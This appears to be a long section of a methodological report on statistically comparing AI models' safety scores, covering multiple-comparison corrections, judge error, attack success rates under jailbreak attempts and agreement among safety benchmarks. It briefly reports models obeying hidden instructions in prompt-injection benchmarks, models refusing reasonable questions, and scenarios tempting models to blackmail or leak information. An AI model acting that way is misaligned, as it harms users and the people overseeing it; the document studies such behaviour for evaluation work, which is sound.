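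Li and colleagues still correct for multiple comparisons after pooling. They apply a max-t threshold to the gaps between estimated scores and convert the resulting intervals into rank ranges. In each category, they tested whether they could determine from the data if Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged in the top ten. With all the votes, they could do so in 87% of cases with pooling, compared with 61% with separate analyses. In the analytical category, the pooled analysis placed the model in the top ten with confidence in every trial, while the separate analysis never did.

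These gains came with some loss of reliability, since the pooled rank ranges sometimes missed the reference rank and those from the separate analyses never did. The ranges were supposed to be right for all ten categories at once with 95% probability. With all the votes, a pooled range for a single category contained the reference rank 95.8% of the time, or an average of 0.42 misses per set of ten. If no two misses fell in the same trial, all ten pooled ranges were right together in only 58% of trials.

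Pooling was also slightly worse at identifying the top five when half the votes were available. That comparison is somewhat biased against pooling, because Li and colleagues took their reference ranks from separate analyses of the full data. The votes measure what people prefer, so three abilities may not also explain how models respond to requests about biological weapons, self-harm and fraud.

### False discovery rate as a middle course

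The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of an evaluator's claims that are false, with the share counted as zero if the evaluator makes no claims. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg introduced a procedure for controlling it. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most α × k/m, where k is its position in the list, and rejects the hypotheses corresponding to that p-value and all those before it.

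In the worked example with models A to D, the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.030, is below 0.05 × 5/6 = 0.042, so the procedure finds five significant differences, as many as uncorrected testing and two more than Holm's procedure. The usual proof requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and comparisons that share models may not meet this requirement. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence but finds only two significant differences here.

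If all the models are equally safe, every claim that one is safer than another is false, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. The two diverge when many of the differences are real, because each true claim allows more false ones at the same FDR.

A known share of false claims is tolerable when someone will check every claim before acting on it. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 450 metrics and flags 40 possible declines in safety. With an FDR of 5%, about two of these would be false alarms. Missing a real decline would be much worse than having to rerun 40 tests.

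It is much less suitable for a public ranking, because each reader relies on only a few of the claims. Suppose a report declares 100 differences, of which 95 are true and involve outdated models. The other five compare the newest models and are all false. Only 5% of the claims are false, but a buyer choosing among the newest models would rely on exactly those five.

A developer can even exploit this by adding easy comparisons. Suppose the smallest p-value among ten comparisons of new models is 0.02, which misses its threshold of 0.005. If the developer adds 90 comparisons with old models that show obvious differences, the same p-value ranks 91st of 100 and passes, because its threshold is now 0.0455. Holm's threshold would still be 0.005.

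The FDR guarantee also depends on which tests are in the family. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests but treats its separate analyses of BBQ and SafetyBench as exploratory and reports their raw p-values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the results for either benchmark.

### What can go wrong with pooling

Pooling does not guarantee control of the family-wise error rate for a particular set of true rates. Suppose nine models have a true ASR of 5%, a tenth has 45%, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The tenth model raises the estimate of τ to about 13 points, so B is close to 1 and the threshold falls to 1.98. The chance of at least one false claim among the nine equal models is then more than half. One bad model can also remove the protection of an overall test for equality in the same way.

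If the nine models differ only very slightly, nearly half the claims about which is safer will be wrong, so defenders need a better reply than that no two models are exactly equal. They can replace the normal distribution with one that allows for outliers, or account in the statistical model for which AI models belong to an older generation. An evaluator who needs a family-wise guarantee can also correct after pooling, as Li and colleagues do.

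The simple version also assumes the AI models are *exchangeable*, meaning that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one to be safer than another. But models from one developer often share training methods, so they are probably more like each other than like another developer's models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, finds that models from different developers differ in safety even when their capability scores are similar.

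Gelman and colleagues would put such knowledge into the statistical model, for instance by adding a level for developers. They concede that this becomes difficult with more complicated structures, and point out that classical corrections treat all comparisons alike too. But with a developer level, a new model from a developer with a good record would get a lower estimated ASR than a rival with the same test results, which is awkward.

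Shrinkage can hide the dangerous model that a safety test is meant to find. If the average ASR is 10% and σ and τ are both 2 points, a model that scored 20% gets an estimate of 15%, with an interval from 12% to 18%. If an evaluator tests it on a quarter as many items and it still scores 20%, its standard error doubles and the estimate falls to 12%, so the model looks safer only because it was tested less.

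The defense of shrinkage is that extreme scores are usually partly due to luck, so shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average. That improvement is averaged over all the models and may not hold for a real outlier. A safety report can reasonably use shrunken estimates for comparisons while also publishing each model's own score and interval, especially when a high ASR would block a release.

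Real safety scores may not resemble a normal distribution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request under one jailbreak template, and a normal curve cannot describe a group in which half the scores are identical. The paper solved this by averaging over three templates, after which no model had a perfect score.

Finally, results depend on the *prior*, the distribution the evaluator assumes before seeing the data. HiBayES works with log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. The prior for the spread between AI models has a scale of 0.1 in its two-model example and 0.5 in its example with AI agents. On a suite of 50 items with an ASR near 50%, the evaluator would need a z of 5.9 to declare a difference if the true spread were 0.1, but only 2.3 if it were 0.5. The prior strongly influences the estimated spread when there are only two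 or three AI models, but with dozens, the scores would largely determine it.

The choice of prior also affects estimates for single prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a prior that gives more weight to refusal rates near 0% or 100% than to rates in between. After five refusals in five attempts, the estimated chance of compliance is 8% under this prior and 14% under one that treats all rates as equally likely.

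Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption that others can criticize, and they recommend checking what data it would predict before using it. For a published ranking, the evaluator should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and tell readers if the conclusion changes, for example if "A is safer than B" holds under a prior scale of 0.5 but not under 0.1.

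## The view that an invalid comparison cannot be corrected

Corrections and priors address chance but assume that two models' scores measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often violate that assumption. Similarly, a clinical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would not show which treatment was better, however small its p-value.

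Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each score must be a valid measurement of its estimand. To check the first condition, a reader has to know how each estimand is defined: which responses count as harmful, what population of requests the suite represents, what conditions the tester works under, and how several attempts combine into one result per request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code.

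### One attempt or many

An ASR is the share of goals for which an attack succeeds, and the evaluator decides how many attempts each goal gets. One-attempt scoring uses a single response per goal, while best-of-many scoring uses many and counts the goal as a success if any response is harmful. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report an ASR of 1% or 98% for the same model, depending on the scoring method.

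The number 392 comes from a published study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The study reported an ASR of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one against the same model. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and scored the one that a separate model rated highest. For the older method, they scored a single response to each request. The 58-point gap could come from a better method or from the extra attempts, and a significance test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

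The number of attempts can affect the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the choice of attack does. Another study reported an ASR of 31% for a Llama 2 model that got one attempt at each of 160 unaltered requests. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the model 50 attempts at each request and found an ASR of 83%, although they also used a different judge and made the responses more random.

Giving both models the same number of attempts makes the estimands comparable, but which model looks safer can still depend on that number. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, while model B always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. With one attempt, A's ASR is 2% and B's is 10%. With 392 attempts, A's is over 99.9% and B's is still 10%. A buyer worried about ordinary users would prefer A, while one who expects persistent attackers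 would prefer B. The claim "A is safer than B" is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

Test conditions also affect the result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against one model in six plausible setups. Five included a system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Across these five, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85% because of small differences in formatting, numerical precision and the filtering of unusual characters. Without a system message, it was 47%. Two laboratories using different setups could therefore report ASRs 14 points or more apart for the same model, and testing more items would only make that gap more statistically significant.

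### Requests that are not harmful

The second condition, valid measurement, can fail before any model responds. The 160 requests in the study above were labelled "harmful", and various models complied with 31% to 52% of them at the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. One was a request to explain how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy, which the category was supposed to reflect. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

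On such a suite, a model can get a lower ASR by refusing reasonable questions. A corrected test would then reliably show that it refuses more often, but a buyer would read the result as evidence that it is safer.

The metric can cause a similar problem. In R-Judge, a benchmark examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe and are scored by F1. Just over half the records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models in the audit, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

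### A false difference that survives Bonferroni

Even with the same requests, attempts and settings, a judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. Let α be a model's true success rate (in this section, α is no longer the significance level). The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. A share α of the responses are harmful and the judge flags TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α are harmless and it flags FPR of those. So

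expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge's error rates follow from those figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
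| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both models, but it misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Reporting its overall accuracy for each model would not reveal that these errors bias the comparison in A's favor.

Suppose an evaluator tests each model on 500 separate items and gets exactly these ASRs. The standard error of the gap is

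√(0.46 × 0.54/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.031,

so z = 0.14/0.031, or about 4.5, and the p-value is about 0.000007. The Bonferroni threshold for 450 comparisons was 0.00011. "A is safer than B" passes easily, although the models are equally safe.

The observed gap would vary with sampling error, but the false claim would still pass about 73% of the time with 500 items per model. Doubling the items to 1,000 would raise that rate to more than 99%, even though more data usually protects against false claims.

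The Bonferroni correction works as intended in this example. The test correctly finds that the judge flags different shares of the two models' responses. The mistake is treating that difference as a difference in safety, and a stricter threshold cannot fix it.

The formula also limits the gap that judge errors can create. If two models have the same true rate, the expected gap between their ASRs is an average of the differences in TPR and FPR, weighted by α and 1 − α, so it cannot exceed the larger of those two differences. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5 scored 36 points higher than Mythos 5.2. For scoring errors alone to produce that gap, the TPR or the FPR would have to differ by at least 36 points between the two models, which is hard to believe. Sonnet 5.5 scored only 2 points higher than Mythos 5.2, and a difference of about 2 points in the FPR would explain that.

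At low ASRs, false positives matter most because nearly all responses are harmless. Suppose model C has a true ASR of 4% and model D has one of 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. If the judge's false positive rate is 1% for C and 5% for D, the expected measured ASRs are 4.6% for C and 6.7% for D, so D looks less safe even though it is safer.

### How much judges' errors differ between models

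Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two of the judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Other work has found that judges favor text from their own model. Studies seldom report a judge's errors separately for each model tested, so it is hard to say how common large differences in error rates are.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. People considered 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. When attackers sent harmful requests without disguising them, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from a Llama model to 58% on responses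 from a Gemma model.

These figures exaggerate how badly judges do on a whole suite. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The labels also measured willingness to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. A judge that checks for usable instructions would disagree with such labels and still be correct by its own definition. The study is good evidence that a judge's errors depend on the model and the attack, but its accuracy figures should not go into the formula for expected ASR.

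Some responses neither comply nor refuse. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small language models, which often produce irrelevant or garbled text. They scored a safe response 1, a harmful one 0 and an ambiguous one 0.5. When 16 of these models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak suite, GPT-4o judged 55% of the responses ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues then recalculated the rankings, counting ambiguous responses as safe, as harmful, as something in between, or not at all. A model's rank moved by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench, although the responses and verdicts stayed the same. On Simple Safety Tests, where only 6% of verdicts were ambiguous, ranks moved by less than one place.

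Large models give far fewer ambiguous responses, so the effect on a leaderboard of frontier models should be much smaller. But a confidence interval around the average score would not show the effect, because the interval is calculated with the value of 0.5 held fixed.

### Repairing judge error with human labels

Statisticians have a good reply to the argument about judges. If people label a random sample of the responses, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error and subtract it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and recommend such methods when a judge's error rates differ between models.

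One such method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). The judge scores many responses, and people also label a smaller random sample. If Ŷ is the judge's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and Y is the human label, the corrected rate is

(average of Ŷ over the large set) − (average of Ŷ − Y over the labeled sample).

The second term estimates how much too high or too low the judge's average is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is unbiased for any number of judged and labeled responses. The evaluator doesn't need to know the TPR or the FPR, and can correct each model's score separately.

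In the example with A and B, the labeled samples would show that the judge's average is about 4 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B. Both corrected rates would be near 50%, so the false difference would disappear.

The corrected rates are much less precise, however. With n judged responses and a separate sample of m labeled ones, the variance of the corrected rate is

p(1 − p)/n + [e − (p − α)²]/m,

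where p is the judge's expected ASR and e is the share of its verdicts that are wrong. With 500 judged and 100 labeled responses per model, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B extends 13.7 points on either side. If the evaluator ignored the judge and used only the 200 human labels, it would extend 13.9 points.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Arawjo's evalstats package uses a version of it. In the example, PPI++ would make the 100 human labels per model about as informative as 144 labels without the judge, and the interval would extend about 11.5 points on either side. Even with unlimited judged responses, it would extend about 11 points, and reducing that to 3 would take about 1,350 human labels per model. A better judge would reduce that number, but the supply of human labels, rather than the number of test items,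 may still limit the precision of a corrected ranking.

The labeled sample must be random. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only flagged responses, so its data can show how many flags were wrong but not how many harmful responses the first judge missed. Arawjo adds that nobody should tune the judge on the responses used to correct it, because the judge's error would then look too small. For a paired comparison, people must label the same items for every model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model, and the software reports no corrected results below 15.

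Many researchers skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo tested this reasoning in simulations with biased judges. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the normal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error agrees closely with people even if it is slightly too generous to one group, and with so little random error, that small bias is more likely to produce a significant result.

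Verdicts on jailbreaks are usually yes or no, and for these Arawjo found the more intuitive pattern, with higher agreement between raters meaning fewer false positives. Agreement on such verdicts is usually measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A kappa of 0.81 still allowed a false positive rate of about 37% in one scenario, though the exact rate depends on the bias that the simulation assumed. A high kappa therefore suggests that the correction will be small, but it doesn't justify omitting it.

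PPI can be combined with corrections for multiple comparisons. The evaluator first corrects each score for judge error, then uses the corrected estimates and their standard errors in Holm's procedure or simultaneous intervals. Arawjo simulated the two steps together and found that error rates stayed close to their intended levels.

Human labels do not, however, correct for differences in the requests or the number of attempts, and they correct the judge only toward the raters' definition of harm. If one laboratory's raters count any willingness to comply as a success and another's count only instructions that would work, their corrected ASRs still have different estimands.

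### Do safety benchmarks agree?

A single ASR can at best measure one kind of safety. To justify saying that A is safer than B overall, different suites should rank models in roughly the same order, or someone has to decide how much each suite counts.

The largest study of this is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They excluded four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the other 48. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models similarly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often near or below zero.

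Models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. A buyer therefore has to decide how much needless refusal matters before asking which model is better.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models more similarly if both used a language model as judge. This predicted similarity better than whether the benchmarks shared a concept. Some of the agreement between safety benchmarks may therefore come from how they score responses.

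A benchmark's label can also be misleading. In one BBQ question, the text says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias test.

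Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, made a smaller comparison of 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to reach a goal. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often on ODCV-Bench but obeyed the hidden instructions in AgentDojo every time.

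Li, Fung and colleagues measured overall agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They found W = 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, for the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. The rounded scores in their table give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual adjustment for ties, which is still no evidence of agreement.

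But this test is weak. With four rankings of 11 models, W must reach about 0.46 to be significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. If the true average were 0.2, the test would usually miss it. Ten of the 11 models also tied at 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranked them. It was one of only two benchmarks that tested the same kind of risk, so the study provides little evidence about whether benchmarks for one risk agree. AgentHarm had only 50 items per model, so a score of 4% had an interval from 1% to 13%, and some of the disagreement must be due to chance.

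*Safety, or Just Capability?*, from July 2026, shows that comparing only a few models can mislead. An early comparison of seven models found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which seemed to suggest that models that refused harmful tasks were worse at recognizing harmless behavior. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that large about as often.

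The larger sample does not prove that the two benchmarks are unrelated either, because leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. The median correlation across the audit's benchmarks was 0.22, which suggests some agreement but far too little for one score to replace another.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed the models' general capabilities. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress in safety. In newer results, capability can still explain part of a safety score, but how much, and in which direction, depends on the benchmark. In the July 2026 audit, more capable models had higher overall accuracy on R-Judge but were hardly better at recognizing harmless records. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information,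 more capable models behaved worse among 21 models, though this relationship was much weaker in a group of 40.

### Several kinds of safety

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that safety has several dimensions. Resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different abilities, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking on both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* takes this position and says that disagreement does not invalidate any of its benchmarks. Desai and colleagues likewise warn against treating weak correlations as proof of poor design. They compare safety with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate.

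Some evidence supports this reply. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, and in the July 2026 audit their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after an adjustment for general knowledge. The two tests of the same behavior therefore agreed, although the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Li, Fung and colleagues found that AgentDojo ranked models similarly in four different simulated workplaces, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. We would expect rankings to stay this stable within a benchmark but change between benchmarks if the benchmarks reliably measure different things.

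The reply is less convincing for benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing. If two refusal benchmarks rank models differently, "refusal" may cover several behaviors, or one of the benchmarks may be measuring something else, such as how well a model handles multiple-choice questions. A weak correlation between the benchmarks doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers could learn more by giving the same models the same requests in both benchmarks' formats.

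Even if safety has several dimensions, a claim about one named suite can be sound. "A complied with fewer AgentHarm tasks than B" doesn't depend on how either model did on AgentDojo. To support it, the evaluator needs to test both models under comparable conditions, check the judge's errors on each model, and correct for the number of such claims. "A is safer than B" without a named suite needs more support. The evaluator can show that A is safer on every suite that matters to the reader, or can publish a weighted average and defend the weights. Statistics cannot supply the weights, because the weights express how much worse one kind of harm is than another.

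## Whether correlated metrics break the guarantee

Most safety metrics overlap, so critics often object that correcting for 450 comparisons makes no sense when many of them measure nearly the same thing. The objection is hard to assess because "dependence" can mean three different things. Tests are correlated when their chance errors move together, for example because two metrics use the same responses or two comparisons share a model. Items are clustered when they resemble each other within a single test, like ten rewordings of one harmful request. True scores are correlated when models that are really safer on one suite also tend to be really safer on another.

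Correlated tests change how the errors of separate comparisons add up, and several corrections can handle this. Clustered items make a p-value wrong before any correction is applied. Correlated true scores don't affect error rates, but they affect how to interpret several wins.

Suppose two suites have no prompts in common, and the true ASRs of 20 models on the two suites have a correlation of 0.95. Models A and B are equally safe on both. A lucky draw of prompts for A on one suite doesn't make a lucky draw on the other more likely. If each suite is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as for unrelated suites. An evaluator therefore cannot use rank correlations between benchmarks to argue that ten suites count as only three or four tests.

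If A beats B on five such suites, each win is separate evidence that the difference isn't due to chance. But if the five suites rank all models in the same order, they probably all measure the same strength, and the wins give little reason to expect A to do better on a sixth suite that measures something else.

### What each method assumes about correlated tests

| Method | Relation between tests that it allows | Safe when tests share responses or models? |
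|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | any | yes |
| Šidák | independent, or two-sided intervals for jointly normal estimates | yes, with enough items |
| Hochberg | independent, or positively dependent in certain ways | no general guarantee |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | independent, or positively dependent in certain ways | no general guarantee |
| Fisher's combination, counting wins | independent | no |
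| Max-t, Romano–Wolf | any, estimated from the data | yes, with enough items |

Bonferroni and Holm allow any dependence between tests because their proofs use only the union bound. If m tests are independent and each is run at level a, they all avoid a false positive with probability (1 − a)^m. The *Šidák correction* sets this probability equal to 1 − α, which gives a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For ten tests at α = 0.05, that is 0.0051, barely above Bonferroni's 0.005. Šidák proved in 1967 that the same level works for two-sided intervals around jointly normal estimates, whatever their correlation.

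Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value and works down until one passes. It then rejects the hypothesis with that p-value and all those with smaller ones. With two p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, Hochberg rejects both hypotheses because 0.045 is below 0.05, while Holm rejects neither because 0.040 is above 0.025. Hochberg is therefore more powerful, but its error guarantee depends on an inequality that can fail when tests are negatively correlated.

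Ranking models automatically creates negative correlations between some comparisons. If B scores as safer than it really is by chance, the evidence that A is safer than B weakens and the evidence that B is safer than C strengthens. With equally precise, independent scores, the one-sided test statistics for these two comparisons have a correlation of −0.5. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) notes that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for one-sided normal tests if every true null hypothesis has nonnegative correlations with all the other hypotheses. A full ranking does not meet that condition.

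Statisticians long believed that Benjamini–Hochberg controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests under any correlation. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the rate can exceed its target under some correlations. Years of simulations had suggested otherwise, so the excess is probably small for most safety tables, but an evaluator who needs a guarantee can no longer rely on the earlier conjecture.

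Fisher's combination fails much more badly. It adds the logarithms of the p-values and compares −2 times the sum with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per test. Suppose five metrics are exact copies of one another, each with p = 0.10. Fisher's statistic is −2 × 5 × ln 0.10 = 23.0, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.011, even though the four extra copies add no evidence. With five identical metrics, the method produces false positives 16% of the time at the 5% level.

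Counting wins goes wrong for the same reason. If models A and B are equally safe, the chance that A beats B on six independent metrics is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. If all six metrics come from the same responses and nearly always agree, that chance is close to 50%, and six wins are little more evidence than one. Using several AI judges only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

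### What caution costs

Bonferroni's protection can be expensive when metrics are close copies. For ten metrics it requires |z| of at least 2.81, whereas ten perfectly correlated metrics need only 1.96. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a given difference needs about 70% more items at the higher threshold. At intermediate correlations, however, most of that cost is unavoidable:

| Correlation between every two of ten tests | Threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% |
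|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.96 |

The Bonferroni correction is far too strict for correlated metrics only when they are near duplicates. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the threshold by just 3%.

Comparisons among models show the same pattern. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 runs, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. Bonferroni lowered the rate to 4.2%, so it was only slightly more cautious than necessary, even though the pairs share models.

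The *Romano–Wolf procedure* uses the correlations in the data and also gains from earlier rejections. It relates to the max-t method as Holm's procedure relates to Bonferroni:

1. Estimate the max-t threshold for all the hypotheses by resampling, and reject every hypothesis whose |t| exceeds it.
2. Estimate a new threshold from only the hypotheses that remain.
3. Reject any that exceed the new threshold, and repeat until a round rejects nothing.

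For ten tests with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the first threshold is 2.72, compared with 2.81 under Holm. If five hypotheses are rejected in the first round, the next threshold is 2.51, compared with 2.58 under Holm.

### How the corrections perform on small suites

Arawjo compared these methods in simulations while building evalstats. The simulated data covered 3 to 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, and 15 to 1,000 shared items. A second set of simulations drew 10 to 100 items at a time from real benchmark results for three or five models. In the table, "error" is the family-wise error rate, which should be at most 5%. "Power" is the share of runs in which the truly best condition differed significantly from every other one.

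| Method | Simulated yes/no scores: error, power | Simulated continuous scores: error, power | Real yes/no scores: error, power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3%, 21.0% | 3.1%, 39.3% | 2.0%, 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3%, 21.9% | 3.1%, 40.5% | 2.0%, 13.4% |
| Hochberg | 2.3%, 22.0% | 3.2%, 40.6% | 2.0%, 13.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3%, 22.8% | 3.1%, 41.6% | 2.0%, 15.1% |
| Max-t | 3.5%, 21.9% | 4.0%, 40.4% | 4.2%, 12.7% |
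| Romano–Wolf | 3.5%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 41.5% | 4.2%, 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6%, 22.9% | 4.9%, 41.6% | 3.8%, 14.4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5%, 26.0% | 3.5%, 45.5% | 2.1%, 15.3% |

Westfall–Young also uses the correlations between tests, but estimates them by permuting the data. Friedman–Nemenyi, an older rank-based method, was so conservative on yes/no scores that its power was only 7.8% in the simulated data and 6.0% in the real data.

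Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. The table gives only weak support for preferring Romano–Wolf. Its error rate is closer to the permitted 5%, but on average it has no more power than Shaffer's procedure, and slightly less on the real data. With ten real items, its error rate was 7.8%. However, the averages combine small and large samples, so they may hide some advantage for Romano–Wolf in larger samples.

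Arawjo makes an exception if any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Evaluators should then use Shaffer's procedure for all comparisons, because Romano–Wolf can exceed its intended error rate. This exception covers many jailbreak tests. A model with an ASR of 2% needs 250 items to produce five successes on average, so the exception will often apply to the safest models. Shaffer's procedure has a weakness in controlling errors of direction, so an evaluator who wants to claim that one model is safer can use the directional version of Holm instead.

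The error rates come from runs in which all conditions were equal. This is why Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer, which all use the same threshold for the first rejection, have almost identical rates. It is also why Benjamini–Hochberg looks harmless here, since its extra family-wise errors arise only when some differences are real.

For simultaneous intervals on fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends Šidák over the max-t bootstrap. On simulated yes/no scores, the max-t intervals all contained their true gaps only 78% of the time with 15 items, and reached 95% only with 100. In the worst setting, coverage was 3%. Šidák's coverage averaged 95% or more for every type of data and sample size, with a worst case of about 90%. Part of this difference comes from the underlying intervals, since the max-t version had to use bootstrap intervals, which perform poorly on small samples of yes/no scores. Šidák's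 intervals were also about 5% narrower than Bonferroni's on these data, but the two thresholds differ by less than 0.3%, so something other than the correction must explain the difference in width.

### Clustered items and the design effect

All these methods start from p-values or standard errors, and clustered items can make both far too small. Take m items that each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. Their average has variance

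[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Suppose a suite contains 200 harmful requests in 10 versions each, and the difference between two models has a correlation of 0.5 across versions of the same request. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 items give as much information as about 364 independent ones. The true standard error is √5.5 = 2.35 times the one that a test for independent items would use. If that test gives p = 0.0001, which corresponds to z = 3.89, the correct z is 3.89/2.35 = 1.66 and the correct p-value is about 0.10. The test would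 therefore give p ≤ 0.0001 for two equally safe models almost 10% of the time.

Holm's procedure cannot fix this, because its proof assumes valid p-values. If all 450 comparisons were between equally safe models, about 10% would still pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00011, producing about 45 false positives. That is twice the 22.5 expected from testing at the 0.05 level with correct standard errors and no correction.

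Clustered prompts can also weaken the evidence from a perfect score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a harmful response. AdvBench exceeds that number with 520 prompts, but the calculation assumes roughly independent trials. A design effect of 2 would reduce the 520 prompts to 260 effective ones, fewer than the 299 needed.

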